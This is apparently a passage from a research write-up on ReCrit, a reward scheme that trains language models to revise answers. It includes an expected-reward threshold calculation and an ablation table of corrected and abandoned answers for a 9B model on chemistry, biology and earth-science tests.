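Under ReCrit's reward, a model scores 1.1 more for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping it, and 1.6 less for abandoning a right answer than for keeping it. If only two answers are possible, changing the first one raises the expected reward only when that answer has less than a 1.1 / (1.1 + 1.6), or 41%, chance of being right. With a reward for the final answer alone, the threshold would be 50%, so ReCrit slightly favors keeping the first answer.

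The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time to Qwen3.5 9B. The table shows averages over tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, as percentages of all questions:

| Training | Wrong answers mended | Right answers abandoned | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward based on the four outcomes | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
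| + adjusted weights for the outcomes | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| + more weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| + separate model that writes the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer increased corrections of wrong answers and abandonment of right ones by about the same amount, so the two effects canceled out. Stronger supervised tuning also led models to correct more wrong answers but abandon more right ones. Assigning a separate reward to each outcome nearly tripled corrections and reduced abandoned right answers from 2.7% to 1.7%.

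The last row shows the results with the separate model, which reads the answers from the conversation, reasons briefly and chooses one. It raised accuracy but nearly tripled the share of right answers lost. On the biology test, the full system with a 4-billion-parameter model corrected 24% of its wrong answers and replaced 29% of its right ones with wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 24.4% to 35.5% because it started with about three times as many wrong answers as right ones.
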